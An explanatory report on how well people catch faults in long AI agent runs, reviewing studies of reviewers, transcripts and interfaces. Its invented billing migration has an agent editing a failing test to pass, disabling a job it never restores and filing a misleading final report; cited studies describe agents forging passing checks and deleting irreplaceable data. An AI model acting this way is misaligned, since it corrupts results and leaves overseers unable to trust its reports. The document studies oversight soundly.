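# How well people can judge the results of long AI agent runs

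## What does it mean to judge a long agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. The user makes a request, receives changed code, a data analysis or a written report, and then has to accept or reject it. The person who makes that judgement is called the evaluator, or reviewer. It is unclear how well evaluators judge these results, partly because most controlled studies used tasks that take minutes, while agents now do work that would take a skilled person a day.

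### One run, from request to verdict

In an invented example, a company sells software by subscription, and its billing module calculates each customer's monthly invoice and sends the charge to a payment provider. An engineer asks an agent to move the module to a new provider, keep every invoice amount the same, and finish with the test suite passing. The job would take her about a day, but the agent takes ninety minutes and 240 steps. A step is one command, file read or edit, together with its result.

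At step 14 the agent rewrites the rule for customers who cancel partway through a month, so that the code divides the monthly price by 30 instead of by the number of days in that month. This makes a test for a February cancellation fail at step 131, and the agent changes the amount that the test expects. At step 190 it switches off a nightly job that emails payment reminders, because the job interferes with a trial run, and it never switches the job back on. In its closing message, the agent reports that the module runs on the new provider, all 212 tests pass, and invoice amounts are unchanged.

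The engineer can look at the outcome, the trajectory and the final report.

The *outcome* is the state the run leaves behind, including the changed code, files or answer and side effects such as the dead reminder job. The engineer can run the tests, which pass. If she is careful, she also replays last month's invoices through the old and new code and compares the amounts. If last month was September, they all match because September has 30 days, but July's invoices would have exposed the fault. An outcome check covers only the inputs and places someone checked, and the reminder job sits in a scheduler that isn't in her list of code changes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion. Only part of the engineer's request has such a criterion. She can check "the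 tests pass" in seconds (though the agent edited a test), but "every invoice stays the same" covers all customers and all months.

The *trajectory* is the full record of the run: the messages, the reasoning text where the developer shows it, the tool calls and their results. Here she could find the edited test and the command that stopped the reminders. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, calls such records transcripts. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Pass rates showed how often the agents failed, and the transcripts helped show why. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which a pass rate doesn't distinguish from inability. But many of the transcripts were as long as a novel, and a trajectory doesn't contain the standard to judge it by. Step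 14 looks like ordinary code, and only a reader who knows the old rule will see that 30 is the wrong divisor. The reasoning text also may not reflect why the agent acted as it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites research that found such a mismatch.

The *final report* is the agent's own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. It takes a minute to read and can be useful. For example, if the agent reports that it could not test February, the engineer knows to look there. In this run, the line about the tests is true but misleading, the line about invoices is false, and the report leaves out the reminder job. An evaluator who reads only the final report has not checked its claims and cannot tell from the wording which are true.

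### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To score the engineer's verdict, researchers need a *ground truth*, meaning the best available independent verdict on whether the work is correct. It may come from tests the engineer never saw, faults the researchers planted, or experts with far more time.

The best available verdict can still be poor. Chen and colleagues cite studies of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, which found that a substantial share of reported solutions passed because of weak tests or leaked training data. Some work can be checked only by human opinion. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently had models design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In such cases the human verdict is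 the ground truth, and one can test little beyond whether the judges agree.

When a ground truth exists, each verdict falls into one of four cells. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator judges 200 runs like the billing migration, of which 180 are correct and 20 are faulty.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 171 (correct approval) | 9 (incorrect rejection) | 180 |
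| Work is faulty | 14 (incorrect approval) | 6 (correct rejection) | 20 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, is (171 + 6) / 200, or 88.5%. The *false approval rate*, the share of incorrect work that the evaluator accepts, is 14 / 20, or 70%. Papers usually call this the false positive rate. The false rejection rate, the share of correct work that she rejects, is 9 / 180, or 5%.

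So an evaluator who judges almost 90% of runs correctly approves 70% of the faulty ones. A colleague who approved all 200 runs without opening a file would score higher, at 90%. Most runs in this sample are correct, so overall accuracy mostly reflects easy approvals. If a study reports only accuracy, without the mix of good and bad work, readers can't tell these two evaluators apart.

A company that uses the work probably cares about another figure, the share of accepted runs that are faulty. Here that share is 14 / 185, or about 8%, but it depends on the agent as much as on the evaluator. If the same evaluator, with the same two error rates, judged 200 runs from an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, she would accept 91 of the 130 faulty runs and about 67 of the 70 correct ones. About 58% of the runs she accepted would then be faulty. The 35% comes from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI,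 2026), which estimates how often agents completed four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. The comparison is loose because the failures behind that figure would include any runs where the agent openly gave up, and an evaluator wouldn't accept those by mistake.

### What length changes

A longer task takes more decisions, so there are more chances for a mistake. If each of the 240 steps had a 99.9% chance of being sound, independently of the others, 79% of runs would contain no fault. At 99% per step, the figure drops to 9%. Real runs do not follow this formula, because an agent can repair a slip that produces an error message. The slips that remain are those that produce no error message, and the evaluator has to find them. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. A "fail" on the migration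 would not show whether the fault was at step 14 or step 190.

In this sense, a long task is one whose parts depend on each other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. An evaluator could judge those problems by sampling fifty answers, but she can't sample the migration in the same way, because later steps build on earlier ones. After step 14, the agent wrote code and changed a test to fit the wrong divisor. The finished module is therefore internally consistent, and the early mistake no longer looks out of place. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent misstates what a tool returned and the error affects the rest of the plan.

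More steps also give an agent more chances to change something that nobody asked it to change. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, or make private data public. A reviewer who inspects only the deliverable, however carefully, will miss such damage.

What the company wants may also change during a long run, which seldom happens during a ten-minute task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that goals in real workplaces can evolve during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the task well. Suppose the finance team sees the first new invoices and decides that annual customers should get one line instead of twelve. Nobody had asked the agent for this, so leaving it out was not a failure, but the work is no longer acceptable as it stands. An evaluator has to know whether she is judging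 the run against the request as written or against what the company now wants.

### How long is a long task?

*Task length* means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. METR measures it by paying professionals to do the tasks and averaging the times of their successful attempts. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Lee reports that by April 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends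 far above 16 hours. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also estimated that errors in the human times might inflate the leading models' horizons enough to warrant a cut of about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would leave Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly eight hours.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it added tasks far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is second-hand, but the case for treating multi-hour work as ordinary doesn't depend on it. OpenAI estimates that agents at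 the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March.

Task length is an imperfect yardstick for two reasons. First, METR's tasks are mostly software work with automatic scoring, and METR says that agents do substantially worse when people score the work as a whole. Second, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A move from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian measured how hard tasks are to do, and the difficulty of judging them may change with length in a different way. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of scaling up results from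 ten-minute tasks in proportion to length.

### What a verdict is for

When the engineer decides whether to accept the migration, she is judging one piece of work, and her two possible mistakes have different consequences. After a false rejection, she has to run the agent again or spend a day of her own time on the work. A false approval puts wrong amounts on customers' invoices. How strict she should be depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes, so a false approval rate that is tolerable for a draft slide deck may be ruinous for billing.

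A researcher who measures a model cares less about any single run, because she wants a success rate over many. Errors do not simply cancel out in the average. If *s* is the agent's true success rate, *f* the false approval rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then the measured success rate is

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

With the evaluator from the table, an agent that is actually right 90% of the time scores 92.5%, and one that is right 35% of the time scores about 79%. The real gap of 55 points shrinks to about 14. The ranking can also flip if one agent's faulty work is more persuasive. If an agent is right 85% of the time and the evaluator approves 90% of its faulty runs, it scores 94%, ahead of the agent that is right 90% of the time. METR relies mainly on automatic scoring, but it flags runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers check those runs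 before METR settles the scores.

Developers also use verdicts as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers typically train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Automatic checks can supply the reward for much coding and mathematics, so human judgement matters most where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Each of the 14 false approvals in the table would count as a success in such training, so training on approval might reward work that only looks right. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users' actions while supervising an agent can also become training data. If the developer collects such data, the engineer who clicks "accept" both puts a wrong divisor into production and labels it as good work for training the next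 model.

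## How often do reviewers miss faults when they check an agent's work?

In the invented billing example, the evaluator approved 70% of the faulty runs, and measured rates are not much lower. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes inserted a hidden fault. The participants left 61% of those faults in the code they handed over. Each task took about six to ten minutes, so the 61% is not an estimate for day-long work like the billing migration. The study is still relevant to long runs because the researchers logged what each participant did and could tell at which point the checking failed.

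### Tasks with planted faults

The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each had six tasks, such as merging overlapping class bookings or removing duplicate check-ins from a roster. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, or reopen the list of requirements. They could submit a task only after the code passed automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

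The researchers controlled what the agent delivered. The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and each round contained one correct solution, one with a *silent defect* (a fault that the supplied checks do not reveal) and one visible failure, where the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

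Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable outcomes, participants repaired the defect in 28 and handed over faulty code in 43. These results measure how often participants approved faulty code, but not how often they would reject correct code, because they had no way to do so. A participant who distrusted everything the agent wrote would therefore have scored very well, though they would have worked more slowly.

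### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues followed 71 tasks from checking through to repair. In 65 of them, participants made at least one check beyond the mandatory one, and fewer tasks reached each later stage.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an extra check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
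| Produced diagnostic evidence | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repaired it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Two more repairs came about by other routes, at least one of them through reading the code, which brings the total to 28.

*Diagnostic evidence* is a test result or observation that would be different if the suspected fault were present. A reasonable test can fail to produce it. In one of the six tasks, a function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version handled cancelled charges correctly but ignored refunds. Suppose a participant is worried about cancellations and enters an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The faulty code returns $50, which is the right answer, so she has tested a real requirement without exposing the fault. If she enters a $50 charge and a $50 refund instead, the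 total should be zero, but the faulty code returns $50. When the engineer in the billing migration replayed September's invoices, her test also gave the same result with or without the fault.

This was the easiest of the six defects to catch, and 9 of 12 participants caught it. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room when one ended at the moment the next began, because it compared the times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants caught that. The other four defects had catch rates between 25% and 50%. These rates are rough, with only about a dozen people per defect, but they range from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

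In 29 of the 43 misses, about two thirds, the participant ran no check aimed at a particular requirement. In 6 of these tasks the participant relied on the mandatory check alone, and in the other 23 the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 5 more tasks the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault, and in another 5 the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In the last 4, participants recognised the fault but failed to repair it. If those 4 are not counted as misses, the miss rate falls from 61% to 55%.

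### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect than when they had missed it, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. A manager would therefore learn very little from asking a reviewer whether she is sure.

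Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other (by subtraction, six caught both and fourteen caught neither). On average, those sixteen rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

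Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect, and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower review catches more faults. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably separated the caught defects from the missed ones. The share of time without typing did differ (62% for caught defects, 43% for missed ones), which would fit with people stopping to read and think.

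Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation barely reached statistical significance. People who often delegate multi-step work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching the faults than people who rarely do.

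Participants also repaired more defects in the second round, 51% compared with 28% in the first. As the table shows, they made extra checks about as often as before but were much more likely to recognise the fault. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for which task people had. Seeing their first-round results may have made participants more suspicious. One reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" afterwards and checking more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the gain, and the study's design can't separate the two effects. Even after seeing their own results, participants still missed about half of the silent defects.

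### Judging a single line of code

People miss faults even when they only have to judge one line of code, and don't have to direct an agent, read its code, invent tests and make repairs within a few minutes, as the participants above did. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres (2026) tested 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant judged whether ten assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. A language model had written each one about the output of a short function, which participants saw along with a description. Half of the assertions in the pool were wrong. A judgement took a little over two minutes on average.

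The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent but leaned towards approval. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

The function with the largest gap takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion compares this output with the elements of the first list that also occur in the second, without removing repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% rejected it, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. As with the refunds, a reviewer can try many sensible inputs without trying one that reveals the fault, in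 this case a list with a repeated element.

Kaufman and Murali then had ten more programmers reason aloud about five assertions each. When these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it (18 of 29 cases), but in 14 of those 18 cases they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. They seldom looked for a counterexample to an assertion that looked right. This resembles the generic checks in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants reran an example and moved on unless something seemed off.

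The times in this experiment are easier to interpret because participants had nothing to repair. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. This gap is far smaller than the near-doubling in *Looks Fine to Me*, and it doesn't mean that people who accepted a wrong assertion would have caught the error if they had looked for another 26 seconds.

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that accurate comments would help, but they found no improvement over having no comment. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions reduced accuracy compared with accurate ones. They also made participants more confident than they were without a comment (4.25 against 3.99).

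Programming experience did not predict accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's study, though it did in *Looks Fine to Me*. Neither result is strong enough to settle whether experience helps. Skill might matter more when people can run the code and have to fix it, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, or the correlation among that study's 36 participants might be a fluke. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are old models. Kaufman and Murali argue that this shouldn't matter much because they were testing people, not models. That is plausible for reviewers' tendency to approve, but the exact rates depend on how subtle the errors are, and newer models may make subtler ones.

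### Why people stop looking

Older research on automation suggests one reason reviewers miss faults. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable system less closely, known as automation complacency, and that they may defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues, who review this research, heard much the same in interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several also said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or time was short, which can be sensible. If this explanation is right, reviewers would check an agent that is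 right 95% of the time less closely than one that is right half the time, and would be more likely to miss each fault it made.

*Looks Fine to Me* cautiously suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is thin, because only six people had the sequence with a correct task in between. The drop is also larger than the explanation predicts. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the extra care had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. Chance or tiredness may explain part of the difference, since for those six people the silent defect was always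 the last task in the round.

Complacency can't fully explain why reviewers miss faults. In the assertion experiment, half of the material was wrong, so the programmers had no run of successes to make them complacent, yet they still accepted 51% of the wrong assertions. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that showing a statement to be wrong may be harder than confirming that it is right.

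Two experiments that varied what reviewers were told about who wrote the code count somewhat against the idea that people give AI special trust. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four code snippets, three with planted bugs. Telling the engineers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, but they rated the same code higher when the label gave the author a senior title. The study measured ratings, not the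 share of bugs found, but some engineers left no comments on buggy snippets, and partway through the study the researchers made at least one comment compulsory.

### From ten-minute tasks to multi-hour runs

No controlled study seems to have planted faults in a large agent-written change spread over many files and counted the faults that reviewers found. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, compare their work with eight related studies of how people produce, check or review AI-generated code, and none of the eight measured this. The most relevant controlled result comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Those developers were judging one revision to one snippet, so reviewers probably miss a larger share of faults in larger changes, but the study doesn't show how large that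 share is.

For real agent-written changes there are surveys and records of review activity. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone submits for review before it joins the main code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests by AI and by people. Sixty-one percent said that they require more evidence from AI, and the share who would block a change while some doubt remained rose from 19% for human work to 44% for AI work. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automated checks. The gap was largest for changes that are supposed to leave the program's behaviour as it was, which is what the billing migration had to do. (The survey always asked about AI second, and its authors treat the gap as an upper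 bound.)

These reviewers are right to worry, but they reported only what they intend to do. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also knew that the checks were incomplete, yet in 29 of 71 tasks they made no check aimed at a specific risk and missed the fault. Data from public code repositories are hard to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that many pull requests by agents received no human review, but they had to count any request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read it carefully and approved it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that people go through more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Neither study measured how many faults the reviewers missed.

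So any claim about multi-hour runs extrapolates from short tasks, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower miss rate. In the experiments, reviewers had a short written list of requirements and a single function to compare with it, and they still often failed to test the requirement that mattered. The engineer with the billing migration has far more requirements, many of them unwritten. The experiments also contained far more faulty work than a good agent would deliver. Four of the six solutions in *Looks Fine to Me* were wrong at first, and participants learned after three tasks that some of their work had failed, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer whose agent has been right for weeks.

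On the other hand, the participants were working on someone else's toy problems, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort. An engineer who will have to answer for wrong invoices may well try harder, and she knows the old code, can ask colleagues and has more than ten minutes. The researchers also designed the silent defects to pass the checks. Some faults that agents make on their own will crash the program or fail a test, and a miss rate for silent defects doesn't apply to those. The miss rate for all faults in agent-written code would probably be lower, but it can't be calculated from these experiments.

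Long runs can also contain several faults, so the share of faults a reviewer misses can differ from the share of runs in which she misses at least one. Suppose a run has three silent defects and the reviewer has a 39% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She would catch at least one in 77% of such runs, but all three in only 6%. If she repaired what she found and then accepted the work, 94% of these runs would still contain a fault. Both the independence and the 39% are assumptions, and the 39% comes from people who had only one small function to check. A reviewer with thousands of lines to check has less time for each fault, although finding one might prompt her to search harder for the rest.

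## Does reading the record of the agent's steps help?

The record of the agent's steps in the billing migration contains the edited test and the command that stopped the reminders, but real reviewers often miss such things even when they have the record. In one controlled comparison, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with an ordinary record and the same number with an improved one. Records are more useful for finding damage that a passing result hides, but experts need around half an hour to find the decisive mistake even in a fairly short run.

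### Working alongside a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research that used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. The tasks were web errands and look-up questions that seem to take a person minutes, so applying the results to multi-hour runs is again an extrapolation.

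In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Magentic-UI showed them its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and another was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. The third was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

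Participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. The most common aquarium error, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this but still didn't reach the right answer, so the ten failures can't all be counted as false approvals.

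In the aquarium task, the agent also made choices without clearly telling anyone. Prices vary by day, and Washington State residents pay a separate price. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

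In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two. A trajectory contains both the agent's descriptions of what it did and the pages and outputs that its tools returned. The descriptions can be wrong in the same way as a final report, so someone who reads only the descriptions, even all of them, has not checked the work.

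Some participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants in the first study complained that the record was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shorter versions. In their second study, twelve people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could also choose "insufficient information". The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, called "citation", was a short text with links from its phrases to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The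 full record was always available.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. When the answer was right, they judged it correctly in 11, 10 and 12 of 12 cases, respectively. The specification's higher scores may reflect easier tasks, because each summary was tested on a different set. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others, and went back to the full record more often.

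People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that they would have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the aquarium task, the right plan is to look up both prices, multiply the daily price by four visits and subtract, and that plan is the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

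A process that looks reasonable can be weak evidence that the answer is right. In a hypothetical case, an agent is right 70% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of its correct runs and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then raise a reader's estimate that the answer is right only from 70% to 72%. If she stops checking whenever the process looks reasonable, she will accept 80% of the wrong answers.

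Looking at the process did help people find one kind of error, a missing step. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. An overview can show that a step is missing from the plan, but it is much less useful for finding steps the agent did badly, because it leaves out details such as a misread page or a guessed price. The full record includes those details, but the reader has to find them among everything else.

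Even a full record shows only what the agent did, so it leaves out any better source that the agent never opened. A participant in the third study worried about this and said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

### Quicker and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface based on the specification. It kept the full record and added highlights, a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with an ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per run.

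The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when the participant recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
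| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The researchers describe these differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. To calculate it, one divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the individual results, then shrinks the answer slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

*g* = (difference between averages / pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4*d* − 1)).

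Here *d* is the number of results minus two. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Dividing that by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67. There were 26 such judgements, so *d* is 24 and the correction is 0.97. Multiplying 0.67 by the correction gives 0.65, and *g* is −0.65 because the time went down. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

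The speed-up is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. It also applies only to errors that people found. Across all judgements, the time saved was 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 (*g* = 0.18), but the interval (−0.52 to 0.94) is wide enough to include a large improvement. Still, the table shows that both extra correct verdicts came from accepting correct answers, and that participants recognised no more wrong answers with the new interface.

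People's confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was more than a point higher with the new interface (*g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). This may be the more serious result. With the ordinary record, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so a manager could have sent the hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals. The evidence is thin, though, because the 22 wrong approvals came from only twelve people and the interval treats each approval as independent.

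The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the log wrongly showed that the agent had met a requirement. This choice was realistic, since an automatic checklist could make the same mistake. The problem is the same as with the pizza order, but in a more convincing form.

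Many participants also used the browser to redo the task, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. A reviewer with five minutes can't redo a day-long job, so reviewers of long runs would depend more on the record. The three studies compare ways of presenting a record. None had a group that saw only the answer, so they can't show whether having a record is better than having none.

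### Damage behind a passing result

The strongest reason to read the record of an agent's steps is that it can reveal harm that a check of the outcome would never detect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software issues, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The runs averaged 28, 33 and 10 steps respectively, and the longest had 200. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built successfully, so the benchmark scored the run as solved.

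Few passing runs had taken an irreversible, destructive action along the way. The audit found between 3 and 14, or 0.3% to 1.2% of the roughly 1,150 passing runs that the paper's counts imply. A keyword search picked out suspicious actions, and language models then read the whole trajectory to decide whether each one was unsafe. The range is wide because the models disagreed. The researchers also came across agents that had faked success, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

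People did more of the work on ordinary mistakes. A mistake here is a decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led it away from solving the task. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers took the labels for all other steps from earlier datasets and checked them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types.

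Those types are less trustworthy than the marked mistakes. A second model sorted the same mistakes, and the researchers measured its agreement with the first using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families of mistake but only 0.30 for the specific types, so Rahman, Kim and colleagues base their conclusions on the families. Their unfinished preprint also still contains placeholders, and it gives the number of runs as 2,620 in one passage and 2,518 in others.

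In the safety audit, the main model flagged 65 unsafe actions across all runs, and 54% of them were in steps that the verified labels marked as correct. The labels record whether a step leads away from a solution, and a step that deletes somebody's data may not do so. People who read the record to check progress may miss unsafe actions for the same reason. For example, the engineer who reads step 190 to check that the migration is on track might see a sensible way to get a trial run working, and not think about the customers who will stop receiving reminders.

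### How long experts need to find the decisive mistake

A quick look at the end of the record is a poor way to find out what went wrong in a run. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Half of the first mistakes came by step 14 in failed software runs and by step 7 in failed terminal runs, although a typical failed run went on to step 23 or 24. Later steps often contain further errors that follow from the first one, so a reader who starts from an error near the end has to work backwards. In software runs, the next step was wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3% after a correct one. In terminal runs, the figures were 58% and 5%.

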